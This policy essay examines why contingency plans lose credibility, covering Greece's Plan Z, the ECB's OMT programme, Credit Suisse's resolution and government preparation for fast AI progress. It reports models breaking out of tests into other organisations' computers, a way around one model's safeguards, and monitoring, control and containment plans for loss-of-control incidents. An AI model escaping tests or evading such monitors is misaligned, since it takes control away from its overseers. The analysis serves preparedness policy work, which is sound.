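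In 2017 the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee recommended that civil servants prepare for both outcomes of any future referendum. If they always did so, nobody could infer from a leaked plan what ministers expected. Officials already meet opposition parties routinely before elections, and nobody takes this as a forecast that the government will lose.

### Secret plans for a Greek exit

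European officials planned in secret for a possible Greek exit from the euro, but they started late. *Inside Europe's Plan Z* (Spiegel, 2014) reports that Jean-Claude Trichet, president of the European Central Bank (ECB) until November 2011, had barred any discussion of an exit for fear that a hint of it would cause one. When the leaders of Germany and France publicly pressed Greece that month to hold a referendum on staying in the euro, nobody had planned for a vote to leave.

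From January 2012, about two dozen officials at the European Commission, the ECB and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) worked on what became known as Plan Z. One participant told Spiegel that they exchanged no emails about it and never compiled a single document. They also kept it from Greek officials. Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, declined an offer to see it, and her officials worried that the German parliament could demand a written copy.

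The IMF's part of Plan Z was a 20-page table of actions, which included switching off cash machines and reinstating border controls to keep money in the country. On 15 June 2012, two days before a general election, Greeks withdrew more than €3 billion. At that rate the country would have run out of banknotes in a day or two. The party that most worried the planners came second, and they never used the plan.

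When bailout talks stalled in June 2015, ten economists and lawyers at the Commission revived the planning under the title "Albania Contingency Analysis & Plan". Dendrinou and Varvitsioti describe the 157-page result in *The EU had to plan for worst when Greece almost ran out*. The planners expected that a default would force the ECB to withdraw its emergency loans to Greek banks, leaving Greece's central bank able to lend only in a new currency. The central bank could convert bank accounts within hours, but there would be no new cash for two weeks. Emergency cheques and provisional notes would follow, and proper banknotes would take at least eight or nine months. About two million people would need urgent help with food, medicine and other essentials.

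If officials had activated Plan Z in 2012, the people with the most to do would have learned of it that day. The Greek central bank would have had to convert the accounts, and the Greek parliament would have had to pass the currency law. Outsiders also had no chance to question the plan's assumptions. Dendrinou and Varvitsioti give a likely immediate fall of 50% in the new currency's value, while Protothema's *Sto Xiliosto* (2026) reports that the plan foresaw a fall of 60% to 80%. Savings of €10,000 would have been worth €5,000 after the first fall and €2,000 to €4,000 after the second.

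Accounts differ on how well officials coordinated the early work. A Deutsche Welle report, relayed by Protothema, said European bodies had studied an exit but never in the coordinated way that Spiegel described. Thomas Wieser, one of the officials Spiegel named, showed a thick exit file on Greek television in May 2026. The file confirms that a detailed plan came to exist, but it doesn't show how well the separate teams worked together in 2012.

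A middle course is to confirm that a plan exists without revealing its contents. *Existence of contingency plan for capital controls in Greece* (Grammatikakis, 2015) reports that Jeroen Dijsselbloem, who chaired the meetings of euro area finance ministers, did this in March 2015. Dijsselbloem added that emergency measures need not mean leaving the euro and gave the example of Cyprus, which had briefly closed its banks. Greeks were already withdrawing money for many reasons, so it is hard to tell whether his remark did any harm. Such a statement can show that someone is in charge, but the public has to trust a plan it cannot see.

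### The bond-buying programme that was never used

In the same summer as Plan Z, the ECB publicised another plan. Investors were demanding high interest rates, or yields, on Italian and Spanish government bonds, partly because they feared a default or a return to national currencies. Higher yields made the debts harder to sustain, which made both outcomes more likely. On 26 July 2012 Mario Draghi, Trichet's successor, said the ECB would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro.

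The ECB's *Technical features of Outright Monetary Transactions* (2012), published on 6 September, set out the terms of a bond-buying programme known as OMT. The ECB could buy the government bonds of a country in difficulty, mainly those with one to three years left to run, and it set no limit in advance on the amount. In return, the country had to accept and follow an economic programme attached to a loan or credit line from Europe's rescue funds. The ECB has never bought a bond under OMT.

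The announcements alone had a large effect. The economists Altavilla, Giannone and Lenza (2014) estimated that they lowered two-year yields in Italy and Spain by about two percentage points and hardly changed those in Germany and France. At yields two points lower, a government borrowing €100 billion for two years would save €2 billion a year. The NBER's *Quantifying the Impact of ECB Policies during the Debt Crisis* gives a fall of four points for both countries, but that figure appears to include an earlier programme under which the ECB did buy bonds, so the smaller estimate is a better guide to the promise's effect. It is based on yields around the announcements, so it is weak evidence of how long the effect lasted.

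*Funding liquidity, credit risk and unconventional monetary policy in the Euro area* (2021) simulates an end to OMT. Italian and Spanish yields rise by around 6% in the simulation, apparently meaning percentage points, but the estimates are very uncertain.

The ECB had publicly justified its bond programmes partly by the risk that countries would leave the euro. *ECB Policies Involving Government Bond Purchases* (Krishnamurthy, Nagel and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2017) attributes only 13% of the fall in yields to a reduction in this risk, 37% to a lower risk of default, and 50% to improvements in the bond market, where too few investors had been willing to hold these countries' debt. The shares are averages for Italy, Spain and Portugal across OMT and the earlier programme, so they may not hold for OMT alone.

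Investors had good reasons to believe the ECB's promise. The ECB creates euros, so it could not run out of them, and it set no limit on its purchases. If it had set a limit of €200 billion, investors would have hurried to sell before the money ran out, because Italy alone owed about €2 trillion. The ECB also agreed to accept the same losses as other bondholders in any default. It had avoided losses when Greece cut its debts earlier that year, and investors might otherwise have feared that each bond it bought would increase their share of the loss. The conditions on borrowers made the programme acceptable to Merkel's government, although the head of Germany's central bank voted against it.

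Most importantly, the ECB would probably have wanted to keep this promise, because the collapse of the euro would have been a disaster for the ECB. Its threat to stop buying if a country broke its economic programme was less convincing, because stopping could have restarted the panic that the purchases were supposed to end. No country has tested either the promise or the threat.

### Why institutions break promises they meant to keep

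Many plans depend on an action that the institution will not want to take. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed this problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government does not want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it says it will not build dams there. But once the houses are there, protecting them is better than letting them flood. Builders foresee this, so they build anyway, and the government pays for the dams.

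Economists call it time inconsistency when the best plan today differs from the one the planner will prefer later, even if nothing unexpected happens in between.

The same thing can happen with a large bank. In this invented example, a government promises that if the bank fails, its investors will bear the losses. Investors who believe the promise watch the bank closely, so it takes fewer risks. But once the bank has failed, imposing the losses would disrupt the economy more than a rescue would.

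| | Investors expect to bear losses | Investors expect a rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the bank fails in a year | 1% | 5% |
| Cost to the country if it fails | £60bn | £40bn |
| Expected yearly cost | £0.6bn | £2bn |

Before any failure, the promise not to rescue the bank is worth making because it saves an average of £1.4 billion a year. But once the bank fails, a rescue is £20 billion cheaper than keeping the promise. Investors know this, so they expect a rescue, and the country ends up with the £2 billion cost.

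The government could solve the problem by ensuring that breaking its promise would do it more than £20 billion of financial or political damage. Or it could prepare well enough that imposing losses would cost less than £40 billion. People often overlook the second approach. A plan that is easier to carry out is also easier to believe, so practical work on contracts, computers and emergency loans can do more for credibility than a stronger promise.

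An AI developer that promises to withhold a profitable but dangerous model faces a similar temptation, and some developers have already changed such pledges.

### Credit Suisse in March 2023

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators made the largest banks prepare resolution plans, which set out how to deal with a failing bank without a public rescue. Under the plan for Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank, the regulator FINMA would have wiped out the shareholders, written off about CHF 16 billion of bonds designed to absorb losses early, and then turned about CHF 57 billion of other bonds into new shares. The bank would have stayed open under new owners, with up to CHF 73 billion of extra capital.

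Years of scandals and losses led Credit Suisse's customers to withdraw about CHF 110 billion of assets in the last quarter of 2022. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank on 10 March 2023 made investors nervous about other weak banks. Credit Suisse announced on 16 March that it would borrow up to CHF 50 billion from the Swiss National Bank, but this did not stop the withdrawals.

On Sunday 19 March the authorities announced that UBS would buy Credit Suisse, its smaller rival, for CHF 3 billion. The government agreed to cover up to CHF 9 billion of UBS's losses on certain assets, once UBS had borne the first CHF 5 billion. The central bank offered up to CHF 200 billion in further loans, half of them with a government guarantee. FINMA wrote off the CHF 16 billion of bonds, while shareholders, who would normally lose everything first, received UBS shares. Holders of the other CHF 57 billion of bonds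 lost nothing.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, concluded in *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) that the international framework for resolution was sound and that the Swiss authorities could have carried out their plan. They chose the merger instead because they thought it was less dangerous. Converting CHF 57 billion of bonds nine days after an American bank failure might have led investors to abandon similar bonds at other banks. Karin Keller-Sutter, the Swiss finance minister, said that following the plan would probably have caused an international financial crisis.

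The plan was also better suited to a bank that was short of capital. Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements, but its customers no longer trusted it. More capital might not have brought them back, whereas a takeover by a stronger bank gave them a reason to stay.

Some of the obstacles were avoidable. The Financial Stability Board found that US securities law could complicate the exchange of bonds for shares, a problem lawyers need to resolve long before a crisis weekend. Switzerland had not yet passed a law allowing government-guaranteed central bank loans to a bank in resolution, though the government had announced the outline a year earlier. Ministers had to create the power by emergency decree. This gap made every option harder, but it does not explain why ministers preferred the merger, which also needed such loans.

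There is a good case that the choice was right. In December 2024 a Swiss parliamentary inquiry credited the authorities with preventing a global financial crisis and put most of the blame for the bank's collapse on its managers. UBS gave up the government's loss guarantee in August 2023 without having used it, and taxpayers lost nothing. But this good outcome cannot show that the plan would have done worse, and the government had accepted a risk of CHF 9 billion that the plan was supposed to avoid.

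UBS's balance sheet is now roughly twice the size of the Swiss economy, and no other Swiss bank could buy UBS. If it failed, the authorities would probably need to use the resolution plan, but investors have reason to doubt that they would.

Time inconsistency explains part of what happened. The authorities could have foreseen that imposing losses on bondholders would look frightening in a panic, since a huge bank is unlikely to fail in calm markets. If that fear was enough to make them set the plan aside, the plan was never very credible. The presence of a healthy buyer was more specific to this case. A better plan would have included a sale as one option, with criteria for when to prefer it. The authorities could then have chosen the merger without abandoning the plan. The Financial Stability Board similarly recommended preparing a wider range of options.

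### Binding the people who decide

A law can make it harder to abandon a plan. In the United States, a 1991 law requires the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, to deal with a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least. The FDIC can make an exception for a threat to the whole financial system, but only if two-thirds of its board, two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board and the Treasury secretary agree. The secretary must also consult the president. In March 2023 they approved exceptions for Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank within a weekend and protected all of the two banks' depositors. The law barely slowed them down, though it prevented any one of them from making the decision alone.

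Laws bind companies and agencies better than they bind governments, which can often change the law. The Swiss government used emergency powers to let Credit Suisse and UBS merge without a vote by either bank's shareholders. A law strict enough to prevent any departure from the plan would have ruled out the merger, even if it was the better choice.

Outside enforcement has a similar weakness when it depends on courts. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled that FINMA had lacked a sufficient legal basis for writing off the CHF 16 billion of bonds, and FINMA said it would appeal. The ruling may bring investors compensation, but it came two and a half years after the write-off.

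For a company, the threat of a fine works only if

chance of detection × fine > gain from breaking the promise

Suppose a company has promised to delay a dangerous product, and the delay would cost it £500 million. If a regulator has a 50% chance of discovering a breach, the fine must exceed £1 billion to deter one. If inspectors inside the company raise that chance to 90%, a fine of about £560 million is enough. Stronger competition makes the promise harder to enforce. If a rival's launch would raise the cost of delay to £2 billion, then even with inspectors the regulator would need a fine of more than £2.2 billion, which a young company might be unable to pay.

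The company could deal with that last difficulty by depositing £600 million with a third party in advance, to be forfeited if it broke the promise. If detection was nearly certain, this loss would outweigh a £500 million gain from breaking the promise, but not a £2 billion gain. Someone independent would also have to judge whether the company had broken the promise.

Setting money aside in advance can also make the promised action affordable, as Credit Suisse's bonds were supposed to do. Investors had already provided the CHF 57 billion and agreed to bear the loss. The plan had funding, but the authorities were afraid of what would happen if they used it.

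Requiring a plan's owner to publish reasons for departing from it is less burdensome and leaves room for sound departures. In the UK, a department's top official who believes a minister's spending decision is poor value for money can ask for a written instruction. The minister can still go ahead, but the department normally publishes the instruction, so it is clear who is responsible. A similar rule for dormant plans could give the owner a week to state which action they had dropped and what they had learned since approving it, though they could withhold sensitive details for longer. In the American bank cases, the law also requires Congress's auditors to review each exception. But embarrassment is a weak penalty for someone who would lose £2 billion by following the plan, so this remedy suits governments better than companies under commercial pressure.

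Another remedy is to give the decision to people who would not lose money or political support by making it. Many countries let independent central banks set interest rates because politicians are tempted to cut them before elections. The Bank of England could prepare openly for a Leave vote partly because it was not campaigning. In many medical trials, a committee with no financial stake in the drug examines the results as they come in and can recommend stopping the trial. The company usually makes the final decision, but it would struggle to defend ignoring a warning that patients were being harmed.

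Independence is less useful if the company chooses the committee's members, pays them and controls what they see. Independent officials may also be unwilling to make a decision with very large political consequences. Spiegel reports that in 2012 ECB officials broadly agreed that unelected central bankers should not force Greece out of the euro by cutting off its banks. Draghi told European leaders that he would first ask euro area politicians to guarantee the emergency loans.

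Splitting the decision between two bodies can help. An independent body can judge whether the plan's conditions have been met, which is mostly a question of fact, and publish its finding. Elected ministers or a company's board can then decide whether to take the action the plan calls for, despite its drawbacks, and explain themselves if they refuse. They could still break the promise, but not by denying that the emergency had arrived.

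## What governments have prepared for faster AI progress

Governments now talk about fast AI progress more readily than they budget for it. In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, officials thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. She said the Commission now expected this within a year. President Donald Trump says AI will eclipse the Industrial Revolution (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). In August 2025 China's State Council set a target of more than 70% take-up of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027, and 90% by 2030. The UK government has published five scenarios for 2030 but does not say how likely each one is.

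Budget forecasts are a better guide to what a government is relying on than speeches or targets, which commit a finance ministry to very little. In November 2025 the Office for Budget Responsibility, the independent body that makes the UK's official economic forecasts, cut its estimate of medium-term productivity growth to 1% a year. Productivity would probably grow faster than that if AI could do most of a remote employee's work by 2030, as it can in three of the government's five scenarios. The UK therefore treats fast progress as unlikely when it plans taxes and spending, even though its scenarios treat it as possible. Other governments may well be doing the same.

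### Forecasts that events have overtaken

Independent forecasters have underestimated AI too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament in which 169 people made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were specialists and others were superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record in earlier contests. By the 2025 review, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Four of those concerned AI test results, and the table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

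| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same general improvement in language models led to all four outcomes, so it is fairer to count the superforecasters' errors as one large error than as four. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen (0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023).

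An error of that size can change a decision. Suppose that in 2022 a government was considering a preparation that was worth funding only if AI had more than a 5% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard by 2025. The government would have funded it if it had relied on the specialists' forecast, but not if it had relied on the superforecasters'.

The forecasters were pessimistic about some technologies but too optimistic about others. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

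Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend. The rule did well partly because many questions were about things that change slowly. Even so, a government could easily publish the trend line beside its experts' judgement and ask them to explain any difference. The tournament is less useful for judging extreme risks, because participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had no clear relationship with how likely they thought a long-term catastrophe was. The error about test scores is therefore not evidence that those who feared AI most were right.

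Trends can also change. METR, an American group that tests AI models, used to estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubled every seven months, which is the figure Fist and colleagues cite. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* describes an update that put the doubling time for recent models at about three and a half months. Over two years, task length would grow about 11-fold at the old rate and about 116-fold at the new one.

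Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* dates a similar acceleration to the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. One of its four measures showed no acceleration, possibly because models taking that test get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not been training them for.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR also calculated from OpenAI's records that training loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The usual scaling laws, which relate loss to a model's size and training resources, would have suggested a slowdown. The records cover only one company's models, tested on its own code. But together with the evidence on task length, they make it hard to justify treating fast progress as a remote possibility.

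### What five governments have in place

A wrong forecast does less harm if a government has a usable plan for the outcome it considered unlikely. The table lists what five governments have disclosed about their arrangements for an AI emergency. Some may also have secret plans.

| | Plan | Owner | Powers | Trigger | Latest public test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | General emergency plans | Science department; Cabinet Office coordinates | Civil Contingencies Act; voluntary access to models | None specific to AI | None specific to AI |
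| US | 2025 AI Action Plan; voluntary model reviews since 2026 | Split among several agencies | Export controls; voluntary agreements | A classified threshold for cyber capability | Tabletop exercises in 2024 |
| China | National emergency plan and generative AI guidelines, both 2025 | State Council and internet regulator | Broad emergency and internet laws | Grades of severity | None known |
| EU | AI Act, which is not an emergency plan | European Commission's AI Office | Can restrict or recall a model | Alert from a scientific panel | None specific to AI |
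| Canada | General emergency plans | No public AI lead for emergencies | General emergency laws | None specific to AI | 2025 exercise |

The UK classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term pressure that makes many other problems worse, rather than an acute risk, an event that would need an emergency response. That description is reasonable, because AI affects fraud, jobs and cyberattacks at once. But the National Capabilities Assessment covers only acute risks, so a department could do well in it without showing that anyone could stop an escaped AI model.

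Unlike an AI-assisted cyberattack or an engineered pandemic, loss of control over AI would not resemble a risk that already has an owner and a plan. The Cabinet Office could keep classifying AI as a chronic risk and add an acute AI scenario, much as it treats climate change as chronic and floods and heatwaves as acute.

China has gone further, at least in its written plans. Its national emergency plan of February 2025, which replaced one from the mid-2000s, includes AI security among the risks that officials must manage. In September 2025 the national cybersecurity standards committee issued guidelines for emergencies involving generative AI. They classify incidents by type and severity and describe how providers should prepare for them, respond to them and review them afterwards. The guidelines are not binding, but Chinese companies have good reason to follow them because the state can order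 a company to close a service. Late reporting is a more likely problem than non-compliance, because providers are the first to judge how serious an incident is and may expect punishment for a serious one.

The EU has the clearest legal route for acting against a model. Under the AI Act, an independent scientific panel can alert the AI Office to a model it suspects of posing a concrete risk across the EU. The Office can then demand information, test the model and, if necessary, restrict it or order its recall. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began in August 2026. These powers were designed for regulation, so they do not assign responsibility for keeping hospitals running. A recall in Europe would also not stop copies running elsewhere.

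Negele, Juijn and colleagues argue in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (2025) that Europe needs a preparedness plan for AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The gaps they describe include governments' limited understanding of the most advanced systems and Europe's dependence on foreign developers and computing power. The second gap is much harder to fill in an emergency, because officials can call an expert the same day but a data centre takes far longer to build.

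Canada held a scenario exercise in 2025 with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet. Involving that office made sense because it can bring the other departments together. But the government does not appear to have published a plan that names who would lead the response to an AI emergency or what would trigger it, so the exercise shows that the government is interested in the problem but is weaker evidence that it is prepared.

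The US began with more institutions than any of these governments except perhaps China. In 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks and essential services, ran two tabletop exercises on AI security incidents with companies. In January 2025 it published a playbook for sharing information. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended revising CISA's incident-response playbooks to cover AI, developing standards and portable equipment for response teams, and creating a centre through which companies and agencies could share AI threat information. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, welcomed these recommendations as a foundation in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), but called them a high-level blueprint that left questions about implementation and legal authority unanswered.

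Congress also ordered longer-range work in the defense act for fiscal year 2026, which gave the defense secretary until 1 April 2026 to set up an AI futures steering committee. The committee was to study the path toward AI far more capable than today's, including rivals' progress, and how the armed forces should adopt and control it. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027. Unusually, the committee's subject is the official forecast itself, but its remit is military and it has no role in directing a civilian response.

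### The response to Claude Mythos Preview

The American arrangements faced a practical test in the week after the steering committee's deadline, when the developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in widely used software, one of them 27 years old. Anthropic thought the model too dangerous for general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave about 40 companies and organisations access so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar tool.

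These were easy conditions for a government. The developer had found the danger itself, volunteered the information and held the model back.

| Who | When they learned of the model | Access to it |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing partners | By 7 April | From the launch |
| Senior US officials | Before the launch | Varied by agency |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Not public | By 19 April |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Early April or before, through the Commerce Department | Reportedly testing it by 21 April |
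| Heads of five large banks | 7 April, if not before | None from the meeting itself |
| CISA | Early April or before | June |
| Staff of a House of Representatives committee | In classified briefings after the launch | None reported |

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell gave the first warnings about the risks from Anthropic's model to bank chief executives on the day of the announcement. RTÉ's *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks*, which draws on Reuters, reports that most of the executives were already in Washington for other meetings. If they had not been, officials would have needed another way to reach them securely. The chief executive of JPMorgan could not attend, though his bank was one of the Glasswing partners.

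Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported on 21 April that Anthropic had briefed CISA but that the agency could not use Mythos. Power companies and banks looked to CISA for advice on which security flaws to fix first. The agency had lost more than a third of its staff, and its acting director told Congress that its resources were more limited than he would like. Axios could not establish whether these problems had caused the delay in access.

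Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the NSA, the electronic intelligence agency, was using Mythos even though its parent department, the Pentagon, had called Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and was trying to cut the company off. Pentagon leaders were telling contractors to drop Anthropic as well.

CISA obtained full access to Mythos Preview about two months after the launch, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). The White House's national cyber director had still not set clear rules for how the agency should use it. Anthropic and OpenAI separately gave classified briefings to the House Homeland Security Committee's staff. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* described the briefings as among the first lawmakers had received on the new models' cyber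 threats.

The White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to admit about 70 more organisations to the scheme. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* attributes this to concerns about computing power and security. Each new partner could fix more software but was also another place from which the model might leak. Officials had no agreed way of weighing that benefit against the risk, so they settled the question in private with one company.

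The spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and World Bank that month showed how Mythos differed from an ordinary crisis. Governments turned to their existing crisis plans for the energy shock caused by war in the Middle East, but for Mythos there were "far more questions than answers", according to Bloomberg Government's *Mythos AI Sparks Fear and Confusion Among Global Finance Elite* (2026).

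Ovais Rehman Shah, a master's student at Cornell Law School, examines the bankers' meeting in *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, published in the Yale Journal on Regulation. The meeting produced no rules, written record or public statement. The banks received a serious warning but no indication of what they had to do. If hackers later broke into one of them, shareholders could argue that its directors had ignored a warning from the country's two most senior financial officials, and neither side could prove what those officials had said.

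Shah wants regulators to agree four things in advance:

1. The conditions that justify calling such a meeting.
2. Which institutions must send their chief executives.
3. A written summary, sent to everyone who attended.
4. A duty on each institution to pass the summary to its board's risk committee and record its response.

Officials may prefer to leave no record, because a court could order its disclosure and companies could treat it as a precedent. Shah replies that existing rules on bank supervision would allow the summary to stay confidential. His proposal would require very few resources, and it would also help the officials by giving the government a record of one emergency to learn from before the next.

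Much of the response therefore worked, in that many defenders had a head start. But Anthropic did most of what a government plan should have provided for. It detected the danger, decided to delay release and chose the first recipients. If a less careful developer had put the model on sale or published its weights, officials would have learned of the model at the same time as hackers.

### What Washington added afterwards

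The White House spent the next eight weeks turning some of this improvisation into a procedure. Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May, with company executives in attendance, but he cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that his former AI adviser, David Sacks, had phoned that morning to object. Sacks reportedly said he feared that a voluntary review would become a licensing system and slow American companies down.

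Trump signed a version on 2 June as Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Frazier and Rozenshtein had described a 90-day period for government access in the cancelled draft. The final order allows up to 30. It works as follows:

1. The developer asks the government whether an unreleased model counts as a "covered frontier model".
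2. The director of the NSA decides, using a classified test of the model's cyber capabilities.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can strengthen essential services before a wider release.

The order also created a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. It directed CISA to help agencies, local authorities, rural hospitals and community banks obtain cybersecurity tools. The order amounts to a plan, with assigned responsibilities, deadlines and a trigger, and it would have dealt with several of the problems of April.

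Its coverage is narrow, however. A developer can decline to take part, and the order expressly rules out compulsory licensing. The threshold measures cyber capability, so a model that could conduct AI research without people, or help design a virus, would not trigger the procedure unless it was also good at hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that 30 days may be too short to find the risks, and that the order relies on existing budgets. The Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in the coming fiscal year. The clearinghouse may still work, but the Treasury would have to divert resources from other work.

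Outsiders cannot judge the details of the government's framework for reviewing AI models because it has not been published. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent by a coalition of advocacy groups in September, asked Trump to release it. The government has good reason to hide test questions that would help an attacker or let a developer train its model to pass. That does not justify keeping the steps of the review secret, and companies, hospitals and foreign governments cannot prepare for their part in a procedure they have not seen.

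Ten days after signing the order, the administration bypassed its cooperative approach. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export-control law to order Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for every customer. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* explains that the government believed it had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the weakness was narrow and that models already on the market posed the same risk.

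The episode showed that the US government can have a commercial model withdrawn very quickly, with a letter and no new legislation, if the developer is in the United States and obeys. But the measure was crude, because it targeted foreigners even though a hacker who exploited the weakness might well be American, and it cut off allied governments that were using Mythos to find flaws in their own critical systems. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) noted that two different departments now considered Anthropic too dangerous, one for use by the Pentagon and the other for use by foreigners. Any British or European plan that relies on an American model for defence should assume that the model might be withdrawn overnight.

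Less than three weeks before the June directive, Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that a White House under pressure would improvise and probably overreach if it had no orderly process. The directive fits that description, though officials with worrying information and no compulsory review to use could fairly say that export law was the quickest tool available.

### The White House accord

After a summer in which several developers disclosed that models had broken out of tests and into other organisations' computers, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers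 of control:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it hacks other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator who checks them independently
- a committee of independent board directors who receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

The US government's AI task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, adopted its charter in October (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). In early December it agreed the first deadlines with AI companies. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards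 in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". A good auditor would make broken promises more likely to be discovered, but there is no fine, so a company that breaks its word risks only its reputation and tougher rules later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

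The accord's larger gap as an emergency plan is that none of its four layers commits a government agency to act if an auditor reports that a model is copying itself onto outside computers. The layers cover what companies should do, and a board committee is supposed to make sure faults are corrected.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three proposals before Congress, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

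Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every three and a half months, it will grow about 35-fold in that time. An interim power covering those 18 months would be worth adding, even if it only made the existing 30-day review compulsory.

### Proposals for better preparation

Researchers have been proposing government plans for AI emergencies since before Mythos, and they agree on much of what those plans should include. Almost all want better information from developers, a known route for warnings, and regular exercises. They differ over how specific the plans should be, how much should be mandatory, and what to fund first.

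*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) assesses whether the US government could detect, prevent and respond to three threats: a system escapes human control, a foreign power steals a model's weights, and users get around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. This approach finds concrete gaps, such as a missing legal power, that a general discussion would overlook. However, dangers outside the chosen scenarios get no attention, which was also the weakness of the UK's old pandemic planning.

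CNAS prefers to build capacities that help with many dangers: awareness of what AI can do, the ability to change policy quickly, and practised incident response. It still wants officials to write contingency plans for particular risks. It also recommends that the White House science office and CAISI work out now how they would make testing and information-sharing compulsory, in case voluntary methods are not enough. If such a plan had existed in June, the Commerce Department might have had a more precise option than an export ban.

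CNAS proposes making CAISI, a civilian testing body, the lead agency for AI risks, under a working group run by the science office and the National Security Council. Executive Order 14409 instead gave the NSA the crucial decision and the Treasury the clearinghouse. The NSA has more experience with hacking and handling secrets, but CAISI could also cover biology and automated research, and foreign governments and companies might share information with it more willingly than with an intelligence agency. The case for CAISI would be stronger if the government widened the order's threshold, which covers only cyber capability.

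*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found no agreement on which warning signs matter and no clear threshold for treating an incident as an emergency. It recommends that governments consider compulsory reporting, track computing resources and agree on a shared definition of loss of control, and that developers prepare rapid containment measures. It warns that containment may fail altogether if an AI system gains control of substantial resources before anyone notices.

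That warning bears on how to divide a budget. Success needs both steps:

chance of stopping the system = chance of detecting it in time × chance of containing it once detected

Suppose the chance of detection is 30% and the chance of containment after detection is 60%, which gives an 18% chance that both succeed. Raising the chance of detection by 20 percentage points increases the overall chance to 30%, while raising containment by the same amount increases it only to 24%. With these invented figures, the money should go to detection first, and it should generally go first to whichever step is weaker. Nobody has reliable figures for the real case, but officials could at least learn from exercises which step fails more often.

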